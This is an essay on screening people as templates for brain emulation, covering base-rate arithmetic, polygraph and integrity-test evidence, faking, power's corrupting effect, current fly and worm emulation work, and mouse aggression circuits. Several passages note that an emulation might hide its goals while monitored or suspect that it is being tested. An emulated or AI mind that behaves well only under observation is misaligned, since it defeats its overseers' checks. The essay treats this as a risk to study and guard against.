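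Anna Salamon, who worked with Shulman, also gives selection a small role. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* suggests that existing knowledge of human psychology could guide the choice of candidates. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) According to the abstract, the vast majority in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. In a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI, then acknowledged the downside with a picture of marching soldiers.

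The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more doubtful that choosing a good template would make emulations safe, though he hopes that projects would select "for exceptional virtue" (*Superintelligence*, 2014). People can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and it is hard to foresee how even a good person would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to dominate the world. The copy might also fail to preserve the template's values. A commenter in an online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*) makes the same point, noting that brain injuries can dramatically change a person's character.

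*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research advances and on whether anyone can secure the computers that run emulations. A careful choice of template would help little if attackers could take over those computers and run copies of anyone they liked. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an emulated person would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity, but expects that person to be mostly on humanity's side. Its main objection to the research is that partial emulations would help companies build dangerous AI first.

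### Who would choose, and for what

A project aimed only at safety might choose people for their character, but a business would have other priorities. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy dominated by emulations, most of them copies of a small number of highly productive people. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion article about the book, points out that even one emulation could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with values or beliefs that let them accept deletion, since an employer could then discard tired copies and start fresh ones. Such an employer would benefit from a willingness to die for a cause, which is also a trait of fanatics.

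People who agree on selecting for character may still disagree about what good character is. In a LessWrong discussion, *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant suggested choosing the first batches of emulations for philosophical competence. Another replied that this would produce a far higher proportion of atheists than humanity has, and that many people would object to candidates who did not share their views. *3. Uploading*, an essay from the same community, criticizes the assumption that humans must be safe because they have human values. A dictator can value comfort, family and loyalty as much as anyone and still sacrifice everyone else's to protect his own.

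Screening for dangerousness avoids some of this dispute. Most people would agree to exclude a candidate who would deceive, exploit or kill others for personal gain, even if they disagree about religion.

### Why a stricter test makes sense here

In criminal justice, a false alarm can keep a harmless person locked up for years. A harmless person who fails the screening for an emulation project loses only the chance to take part, and the project may need just a few people. Failing to screen out a dangerous person is much worse than mistakenly releasing one, because the project could copy that person thousands of times before anyone noticed.

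Carboncopies, an organization that works on brain emulation, disagrees that copying a bad person a hundred times would make them smarter or more dangerous, because none of the clones would understand nuclear physics if the original didn't. That is right about knowledge, but it leaves out coordination. A human conspirator has to find accomplices and trust them not to talk. Copies made from the same saved state would start with the same aims, which Shulman thinks would let them work together even without laws or contracts.

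Rejecting a candidate would do more harm if emulation let people survive death, or if everyone were eventually going to be emulated. The case for a strict test is therefore strongest for the first few templates.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidates, or 1%, would be dangerous as emulations, and that a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. It would fail 75 of the dangerous candidates and pass 25. It would also pass 7,425 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of people who are dangerous despite passing is

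(1 − sensitivity) × base rate ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)]

or 25 ÷ 7,450, which is 0.34%. If the project picked five templates at random from those who passed, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁵, or 1.7%. Without the test it would be 4.9%.

About 97% of the people who failed the test would be harmless. That would be intolerable in a court, but the project would still have 7,450 candidates for five places, so it could reject many more. The table shows what would happen if the project raised the passing score on the same test, assuming that the scores of dangerous and harmless people follow bell curves of equal width.

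| Harmless candidates who pass | Dangerous candidates who pass | Share of passers who are dangerous | Chance of at least one among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 (no test) | 100 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 7,425 | 25 | 0.34% | 1.7% |
| 4,950 | 8.9 | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Passing only a tenth of the harmless candidates would cut the risk to less than a twentieth of its level without a test. But this test has an AUC of about 0.83, which is better than most risk assessment tools. An equally strict test with a more typical AUC of 0.70 would pass a group in which 0.22% were dangerous. The gain also depends on the extreme ends of the two curves, where researchers have the least data.

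Adding a second test could also reduce the risk. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would cut the dangerous share from 0.34% to 0.11%. If dangerous people who had passed the first test had a 50% chance of passing the second, instead of 25%, the share would be 0.22%. If they all passed the second test too, it would catch nobody new.

Tests of character probably tend to be wrong about the same people. A charming manipulator might use the same skill to pass an interview, a questionnaire and a reference check. The best argument for including a brain measure, even a weak one, is that it might fail for different reasons. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people a brain scan and another test of character, then check whether the scan identified dangerous people whom the other test had missed.

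### Five templates or five thousand

A project could also limit the damage from a mistake by copying more people. In the LessWrong discussion, the defender of emulation wants to copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that if some turn out to be "evil sociopaths", the rest can join together to enforce norms, as people do now. Eckersley and Sandberg also tentatively favor a larger first population, which they think is more likely if brains are scanned before neuroscientists fully understand them.

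If the project made the same number of copies of each template, the expected share of dangerous copies would be 0.34% whether it used five templates or 5,000. With five, there would be a 98.3% chance that no copies were dangerous and a 1.7% chance that at least a fifth were. With 5,000, some templates would almost certainly be dangerous, but only about 17, and the others would outnumber them by nearly 300 to one.

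The larger group seems safer if its dangerous minority can't do catastrophic harm alone or copy itself faster than everyone else. A group of five would be safer if a single dangerous emulation could seize control. A project that needed 5,000 templates would also have to use a less strict test, because only about 990 of the 10,000 candidates would pass the strictest one in the table.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

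Screening government staff for spies is probably the closest existing case. As with the people likely to be chosen as templates, most of those screened have clean records, very few are dangerous, and missing a dangerous person can do enormous harm. American agencies have long used the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from the recordings whether the person is lying.

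The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of them spies, to illustrate the problem. It assumes an AUC of 0.90, higher than the council thought the polygraph could achieve in screening.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
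| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

The first threshold puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it catches, and the second misses eight of the ten spies. The council called this an unacceptable choice for the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

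The first threshold would be much easier to accept for an emulation project. The 1,598 loyal people who failed would lose only a place in the project, and the share of spies would fall from 0.1% of everyone screened to 0.024% of those who passed. The council's numbers are therefore a weaker argument against screening templates than against screening staff.

Its criticisms of the evidence are harder to avoid. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy involved lies about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Only one flawed field study dealt directly with screening job applicants. Such screening also involves predicting future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as whether someone who has used illegal drugs is more likely to spy. A project choosing templates would have to extrapolate further, from an ordinary human life to acts that no human has ever been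 able to commit.

The council also warned about countermeasures, because people can consciously alter every bodily response that the polygraph records. Spies have the strongest reason to learn how. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several screening methods but found no serious studies of such combinations. It found that none of the alternatives, including measures of brain activity, had outperformed the polygraph.

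Another danger is overconfidence. The council feared that agencies that trusted the polygraph too much would relax their other security measures. An emulation project could similarly give screened emulations more freedom. The 75% test above cuts the risk to about a third. If the project dropped safeguards because an emulation had passed, and this made a dangerous emulation more than three times as likely to cause a disaster, the project would have been safer without the test.

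Research on questionnaires for job applicants is not much more encouraging. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies of integrity tests, which ask about things such as theft and attitudes to rule-breaking. Scores correlated at 0.42 with self-reported misconduct, but only at 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records. People who admit to bad attitudes on one form probably also admit to bad behavior on another, so the lower figure better indicates how well the tests catch people who hide their misconduct. That figure is about the same as the largest brain correlation that Marek and colleagues could replicate.

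### The wrong people and the wrong outcome

The brain studies of offenders help little in choosing templates. The New Mexico researchers predicted rearrest among prisoners, most of whom had been dependent on drugs. Templates would probably be accomplished volunteers with no convictions, and the main fear would be that they might abuse power.

Selecting against a marker of poor self-control could even favor the wrong candidates. If weak anterior cingulate activity did reflect trouble learning from mistakes, screening for it might exclude an impulsive but kind person and admit a patient schemer who rarely made errors. Measures of callousness would be more relevant, but brain findings have been least consistent for callous traits.

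Validating a test for abuse of power would be slow. If 2% of people in senior positions were caught seriously abusing their power over ten years, researchers would have to test 5,000 people and follow them for the whole decade to observe 100 cases, the usual minimum for a validation study. They would also miss those who abused their power without being caught, who might be the most dangerous people to emulate.

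### Life history and people who know the candidate

A candidate's past conduct may be better evidence than brain measures. Someone who has run a hospital ward, a company or a research group has had power over other people for years. A project could look at how they treated subordinates, what they did when they thought nobody would check, and whether they ever gave up power they could have kept. Stephen Morse argues that actions are better evidence than brain images, and his argument applies well here because this conduct is much closer to what the project needs to predict.

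A clean record is most informative when the person has had chances to do harm. A shy mathematician may have no complaints against them because they have never supervised anyone. A manipulative executive may also have none, because the people they hurt signed confidentiality agreements or were afraid to speak. If the project accepts only people who have held real power and used it well, it will have fewer candidates and can't be as strict with its other tests.

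People who know a candidate can fill in some of what records leave out. When Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones pooled the research in 2010, they found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. In the Berlin prison study, officers' ratings of inmates also seemed to add some information to a checklist.

A project would learn most about a candidate from people the candidate did not choose, particularly former subordinates, because manipulative people often treat their superiors well. These informants would need protection, since few people would criticize a former boss who might soon exist in a million copies and be able to find out who said what.

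### Faking a good character

Personality tests are cheap, but a candidate who wants to pass can usually guess the right answers. In 2006, Scott Birkeland and colleagues compared job applicants with people who were not applying for jobs. The applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that employers most obviously want. Much of the gap is probably due to faking, though applicants may also really differ a little from other people.

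Faking matters when dangerous people do it more than harmless ones. If everyone raised their score by the same amount, it would do little harm because the ranking would stay the same. In the example with the 75% test, harmless candidates score about 1.35 standard deviations better than dangerous ones on average. If the dangerous candidates improved their scores by one standard deviation and the harmless candidates answered honestly, 5.2 dangerous candidates would pass the strictest cutoff in the table instead of 0.4. The dangerous share among those who passed would be 0.52%, which is about 12 times the share in the table and half the share without a test.

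A strict cutoff is least reliable when candidates know what the test is looking for, because the people with the best scores may include the best liars. Brain measures might be harder to fake than questionnaires, but the polygraph shows that people can fake bodily measures too. A candidate who wanted to be copied could also practice a laboratory task for months. None of the rearrest studies tested whether prisoners could change their results on purpose.

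### People who change when they gain power

Even an honest candidate may not know how they would behave with much more power. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested how power affects behavior in games played for real money. Leaders decided how to split payments with their followers, and could enrich themselves at the group's expense. Leaders with more followers or more freedom to choose did so more often. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep power from corrupting them over time.

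Other research suggests that the effect depends on the person. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment in 2012. Feeling powerful went with less selfish behavior in people who saw being moral as an important part of their identity, and with more selfish behavior in those who didn't. If that held at much higher stakes, selection could work well, since power would make the right template behave better. But the researchers relied on people's own reports of their moral identity, which a candidate could fake, and the stakes in such experiments are tiny compared with control of an army of copies.

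The 1% in the worked example may be a reasonable guess for the share of people who are already callous and exploitative, but it could be far too low for the share who would become dangerous if given enormous power. If that share were 20%, 7.7% of those who passed the same 75% test would still be dangerous. The chance that at least one of five templates is dangerous would be 33% with the test and 67% without it.

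A project could give candidates more and more power over money or staff and watch how they used it. This would be closer to the real temptation than any questionnaire or scan, but a patient candidate could behave well until the trial ended. Bostrom makes the same point about emulations, which might hide their goals while anyone was monitoring them.

Bostrom therefore suggests relying on institutions as well as selection. A project could increase the intelligence of a few emulations at a time, have unmodified ones check the enhanced ones for changed motives, and keep any corrupted ones away from important decisions. These checks would apply even to emulations of the best-chosen person. But they would take time and computing power, and Bostrom warns that a project racing against competitors might not have enough of either.

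## Whether the markers would still work in an emulated mind

Bostrom's proposed checks depend on noticing when an emulation's motives have changed. A project could repeat the tests it gave the template or look for signs of danger in the simulated brain. But researchers developed all the markers covered so far on living people with bodies. Any given marker might be impossible to calculate from an emulation, and even if someone could calculate it, it might not predict what the emulation does.

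### From worms and flies to people

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of that person would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

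Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of worm, zebrafish, fruit fly, mouse and human brains on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce a few basic behaviors. A model of the young zebrafish can predict some of the fish's brain activity a short time ahead, but it has no body and doesn't turn what the fish sees into movement.

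Fruit fly models have attracted the most attention. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned its antennae and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited achievement. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate a fly's walking, then move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script, with rules such as grooming when there is dust and feeding when there is sugar, would have produced much the same video. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed in The Transmitter's *'Digital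 sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly."

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading such a video can be. They connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. Similarly, an emulated person might give kind and sensible answers in an interview but lack whatever kept the template from doing harm.

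Comparing a model's neural activity with a live animal's is a better test. 科学网's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a virtual fruit fly presented at a neuroscience conference in November 2026. Its developers connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, its neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in live flies making similar movements.

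No one is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model that only learned to reproduce the data would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

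A complete wiring diagram would still lack much of the information needed to copy a brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and oxytocin that change how whole circuits respond. Eon Systems acknowledges that its simulated fly largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes. These omissions matter for predicting violence because anger and fear depend on such chemicals.

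### Calculating each marker

An emulated mind would need a simulated body to have a heart rate. The brain can speed up or slow down the heart, but the resting rate also depends on the heart itself and on physical fitness, so programmers would have to choose settings for both. Changing one number could move an emulation into or out of the slow-pulse group. If every emulation had the same simulated heart and body, their heart rates would differ only because their brains regulated the heart differently. Heart rate might then measure fearlessness better, but it would no longer be the same measure that was linked to convictions in Sweden.

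Skin conductance is more promising. The Mauritian researchers compared each child's responses to two tones, so the larger response would still be larger if simulated sweat glands were twice as active as real ones. Researchers could also leave out the skin and record the signals the brain sends to the sweat glands. The emulation would still have to hear the tones and find the loud noise unpleasant.

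An fMRI scan depends on blood flow, which an emulation that models only nerve cells would lack. Programmers could simulate the blood vessels too, or use imaging researchers' existing formulas to estimate the blood response from nerve activity. They could also measure activity in the simulated anterior cingulate directly, which would avoid the delay and blurring that blood flow introduces. But a direct measure would not be in the scanner's units, so the hazard ratios from the 2013 study would not apply to it. To convert between the two measures, researchers would have to scan many people during the go/no-go task, emulate them and give the emulations the same task. The blood-flow marker from the Swedish patients would need a similar conversion.

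Researchers could measure an emulation more precisely than a person in such a task. Each New Mexico prisoner's brain score was an average over about 20 mistakes, which leaves a lot of random noise. Researchers could restart an emulation from the same saved state until they had 2,000 mistakes, which would cut the noise to about a tenth. The added precision would help only if the marker is really related to conduct, which Allen's results put in doubt.

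EEG may be the easiest brain recording to reproduce, because the physics is well understood. The voltage at an electrode is a weighted sum of the currents in the brain:

voltage = *w*₁ × current₁ + *w*₂ × current₂ + …

Each weight depends on where the current is, which way it flows and how well the skull and scalp conduct electricity. Current enters one part of a neuron and leaves through another, and this separation creates the voltage outside the cell. Each neuron in Eon's fly is a single point, so its currents would produce no such voltage. An emulation would need more detailed neurons or a way to approximate the voltage. Even a perfectly calculated EEG would be hard to interpret, because the findings from New Mexico and Rotterdam conflict.

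Gray matter volume and brain age describe the tissue, so researchers should measure them with an ordinary scan while the person to be emulated is alive. Preparing and slicing the brain afterward could change its size. Software neurons take up no space, so the emulation has no volume to measure. If a project scanned a 35-year-old and ran the emulation for ten simulated years, the brain-age estimate would not change unless the emulation also modeled the growth and loss of tissue. The estimate would also be the same for every copy, so it could not show which of 1,000 copies had become dangerous.

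A test for the MAOA gene has the same limitation. The template's cells contain the gene, but an emulation would reflect its effects only if the programmers modeled the enzyme the gene produces.

Interviews and behavioral tests would need the fewest changes. An emulation that can talk can answer the PCL-R interviewer's questions, and one that can press a virtual button can do the go/no-go task. But a new emulation would have only its template's records, so an examiner who scored the checklist again after a year would mix the template's childhood with the emulation's recent conduct. Faking could also become easier, because an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person would have almost 17 minutes to think during a one-second pause.

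### Why a marker could stop predicting

To find out whether any of these markers still predicts harm, researchers would have to measure them in emulations and then record what the emulations do. No such data exist, and many copies of a few people would provide less evidence than the same number of different people. If a project ran 1,000 copies of each of five templates, it would have 5,000 emulations but only five different values for brain age. With five independent people, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The copies could still show how one person's conduct varies with circumstances.

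Without outcome data from emulations, a project would have to assume that relations found in people, mostly prisoners, also hold for emulations. Copying errors are one reason to doubt this. The hypothalamus, for example, is a deep region involved in aggression and other basic drives. If it were copied inaccurately but the anterior cingulate were copied well, an emulation could have a low-risk score and a much worse temper than the person it was copied from. A different error could distort the score without changing the person's character.

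Speed could also change what a marker means. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a day spent waiting for a reply would feel like almost three years. An impulsive person might calm down in that time instead of lashing out, while a resentful one would have years to plan revenge. The tasks used with prisoners measure reactions lasting fractions of a second, and provide little information about either response.

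An emulation's surroundings would be different too. The New Mexico prisoners' chances of rearrest depended on drugs, friends, jobs and police patrols. An emulation might have no drugs, no neighborhood and perhaps no company except its own copies. It might also have abilities no prisoner has had. A small calculation shows how these differences could make even a perfectly measured marker useless.

Suppose a marker detects impulsivity. Among people released from prison, 6% of those it flags and 2% of the others commit impulsive violence, and 1% of each group commit planned violence. The total rates are 7% and 3%, so flagged people are more than twice as likely to be violent. Now suppose emulations have a tenth as many chances for impulsive violence, but their new powers make planned harm five times as common. The total rates become 5.6% and 5.2%. The marker still detects impulsivity just as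 well, but it hardly distinguishes dangerous emulations from safe ones.

Editing could break the relation more directly. If a company wanted its emulations to pass a test of anterior cingulate activity, it could turn up the response to mistakes, which would improve their scores without necessarily improving their conduct. As with the worm that walked like a fly, a system can be trained to produce an output without working in the way that normally produces it.

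Even much smaller changes, such as using OxRec in England, have caused problems. Researchers could recalibrate OxRec for England only because they knew who had reoffended there. Nobody would have that information about emulations at first.

### An aggressive state in the mouse brain

The strongest argument for looking inside an emulation is that researchers could read the activity of every simulated neuron, including neurons deep in the brain that fMRI can't separate in people. Animal experiments suggest that some of those neurons are much more closely related to aggression than anything measured in the rearrest studies.

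In mice, the key region for aggression is a small part of the hypothalamus called the VMHvl. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, silencing this area stops males from attacking each other, and stimulating it makes them attack females and even objects. These experiments provide evidence that activity in the region causes aggression, which brain scans of offenders can't do.

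*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) reports an analysis of recordings from microscopes mounted on the heads of male mice. Another male entered each mouse's cage, and the researchers noted when the resident sniffed, mounted or attacked him. Few neurons were active only during attacks, so the researchers fitted a model that summarized the activity of all the recorded neurons in seven or eight numbers. In the six mice they analyzed most closely, one of these numbers rose and fell with the intensity of the encounter. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during aggressive mounting and 0.82 during attacks. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

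Unlike the other numbers, this one faded slowly, staying high between attacks and for tens of seconds after the intruder had gone. The researchers call this pattern a line attractor. It works like a ball in a long, nearly level valley. A sudden event, such as the arrival of a second intruder, pushes the ball up the side, but it soon rolls back down to near where it started. The ball's position along the valley corresponds to the intensity of the aggression and changes only gradually.

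The speed of fading varied between mice. It follows roughly this rule:

activity left after *t* seconds = starting activity × exp(−*t* ÷ *τ*)

A larger *τ* means the state lasts longer. The values in these experiments were roughly 50 to 200 seconds. A minute after a fight, a mouse with a *τ* of 50 seconds would have 30% of the activity left, and one with a *τ* of 200 seconds would have 74%.

In 14 mice, differences in *τ* accounted for 77% of the variation in how much time they spent attacking, though with so few mice, a standard formula gives a range of about 42% to 92% for the true figure. By comparison, the largest brain correlation that Marek and colleagues could replicate in people accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a trait. The mouse researchers took both measures from encounters with intruders, so the correlation they found is with current aggression, not later attacks.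 More fighting might itself have prolonged the activity.

*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, then tested whether the neurons themselves sustain the pattern. Mice can't fight while a microscope holds their heads still, so the researchers had them watch another male attack, which produces a similar pattern in largely the same neurons. They then removed the other mice and used lasers to activate five of these neurons in each of eight mice, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Each pulse raised the activity of the wider group, which didn't fall back to its starting level before the next pulse. When the researchers instead activated five neurons associated with a faster pattern, the effect soon disappeared.

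Mice whose slow-pattern neurons had stronger effects on one another also had longer-lasting states (*r*² = 0.87). The mice were genetically almost identical, so experience may have produced some of these differences. However, stimulating the five neurons caused no obvious change in behavior. The experiment shows that they can maintain the state, but not that this makes a particular mouse more violent.

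An emulation could also easily lose the pattern by leaving out slow chemical signals. In models of the circuit by Vinograd and colleagues, fast connections alone could not keep the activity going for long enough. The models needed slow chemical signals with effects lasting about 20 seconds. The researchers also cite work in which both the pattern and the aggression depended on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin, the kind of signal that most brain models omit. A copy with perfect wiring but only fast connections might therefore appear calm on this measure however aggressive the template was.

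### Fighting flies

In 2014 Kenta Asahina and colleagues in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a small cluster of neurons that male flies have and females lack. Activating these neurons made males fight more and silencing them made males fight less, but neither changed how much males courted each other. Activating them had much less effect in flies with mutations in the gene for tachykinin, a chemical signal, so a wiring diagram alone would miss part of the cause of aggression in flies too.

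In 2015 Eric Hoopfer and colleagues searched more than 2,000 genetic lines of flies for neurons that promote aggression. They identified a group of eight to ten, known as P1 neurons, that could make males fight. After a brief activation, the flies stayed more aggressive for minutes. But stronger activation made the males court instead, and they resumed fighting when the activation stopped. Someone who saw only that these neurons were active could not tell whether the fly was about to fight or to court.

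Flies would be good animals for testing whether a marker still works in an emulation. Researchers could record these neurons in live flies, count how often each fly fought, and then check whether an emulation of each fly had the same activity and fought as often. They would need a separate wiring diagram for each fly, a brain model that includes tachykinin, and a body model that can fight.

### Aggression and human character

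Even a perfect human version of the mouse measure would be a poor test of character. A male mouse that attacks an intruder is defending its territory, which is normal for the species. The measure might identify people who get angry easily and stay angry, but many of them never hurt anyone. It would probably miss a calm poisoner, or an official who signs an order that will starve a province and believes it is right. In someone who might control thousands of copies, planned or principled harm is a greater concern than a bad temper.

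The closest animal evidence on planning comes from mice that learn to poke their noses into a hole for the chance to fight. The VMHvl seems to be involved in this behavior as well as in the attack itself. But these mice are pursuing an immediate reward, which is very different from hiding an intention for years or killing for a cause.

The measure is also not entirely specific to aggression. Nair and colleagues found a similar slow pattern in the VMHvl when male mice mated, though the two patterns shared less than a tenth of their contributing neurons. To read the measure in an emulated person, researchers would need to know which neurons did what in that person's brain, and human brains vary more than those of inbred mice. Vinograd and colleagues also used only males that had already attacked another male in a ten-minute test, so their results can't show whether the measure separates violent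 animals from peaceful ones.

### Running the emulation through trials

A project could test an emulation's behavior in ways that are impossible with people. It could save the emulation's state, offer the emulation a bribe, a weapon or control of a company, record what it did, and then restore the saved state and try something else. The emulation would have no memory of the earlier trials, so it couldn't learn from them how to pass. If it did nothing harmful in 3,000 independent trials, the project could be 95% confident that the emulation would do harm in fewer than one in 1,000 similar situations.

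Researchers could also monitor the aggression circuits during these trials and check whether the emulation ever behaved well while its brain activity suggested aggression. But they would need to know how often harmless people show the same mismatch, since anyone can be furious and still behave decently. The results would apply only to situations like the ones staged, and the emulation would probably be most likely to suspect a test when someone offered it control of a country. Researchers would also have to consider whether they were mistreating a person by putting them through thousands of threats and temptations.
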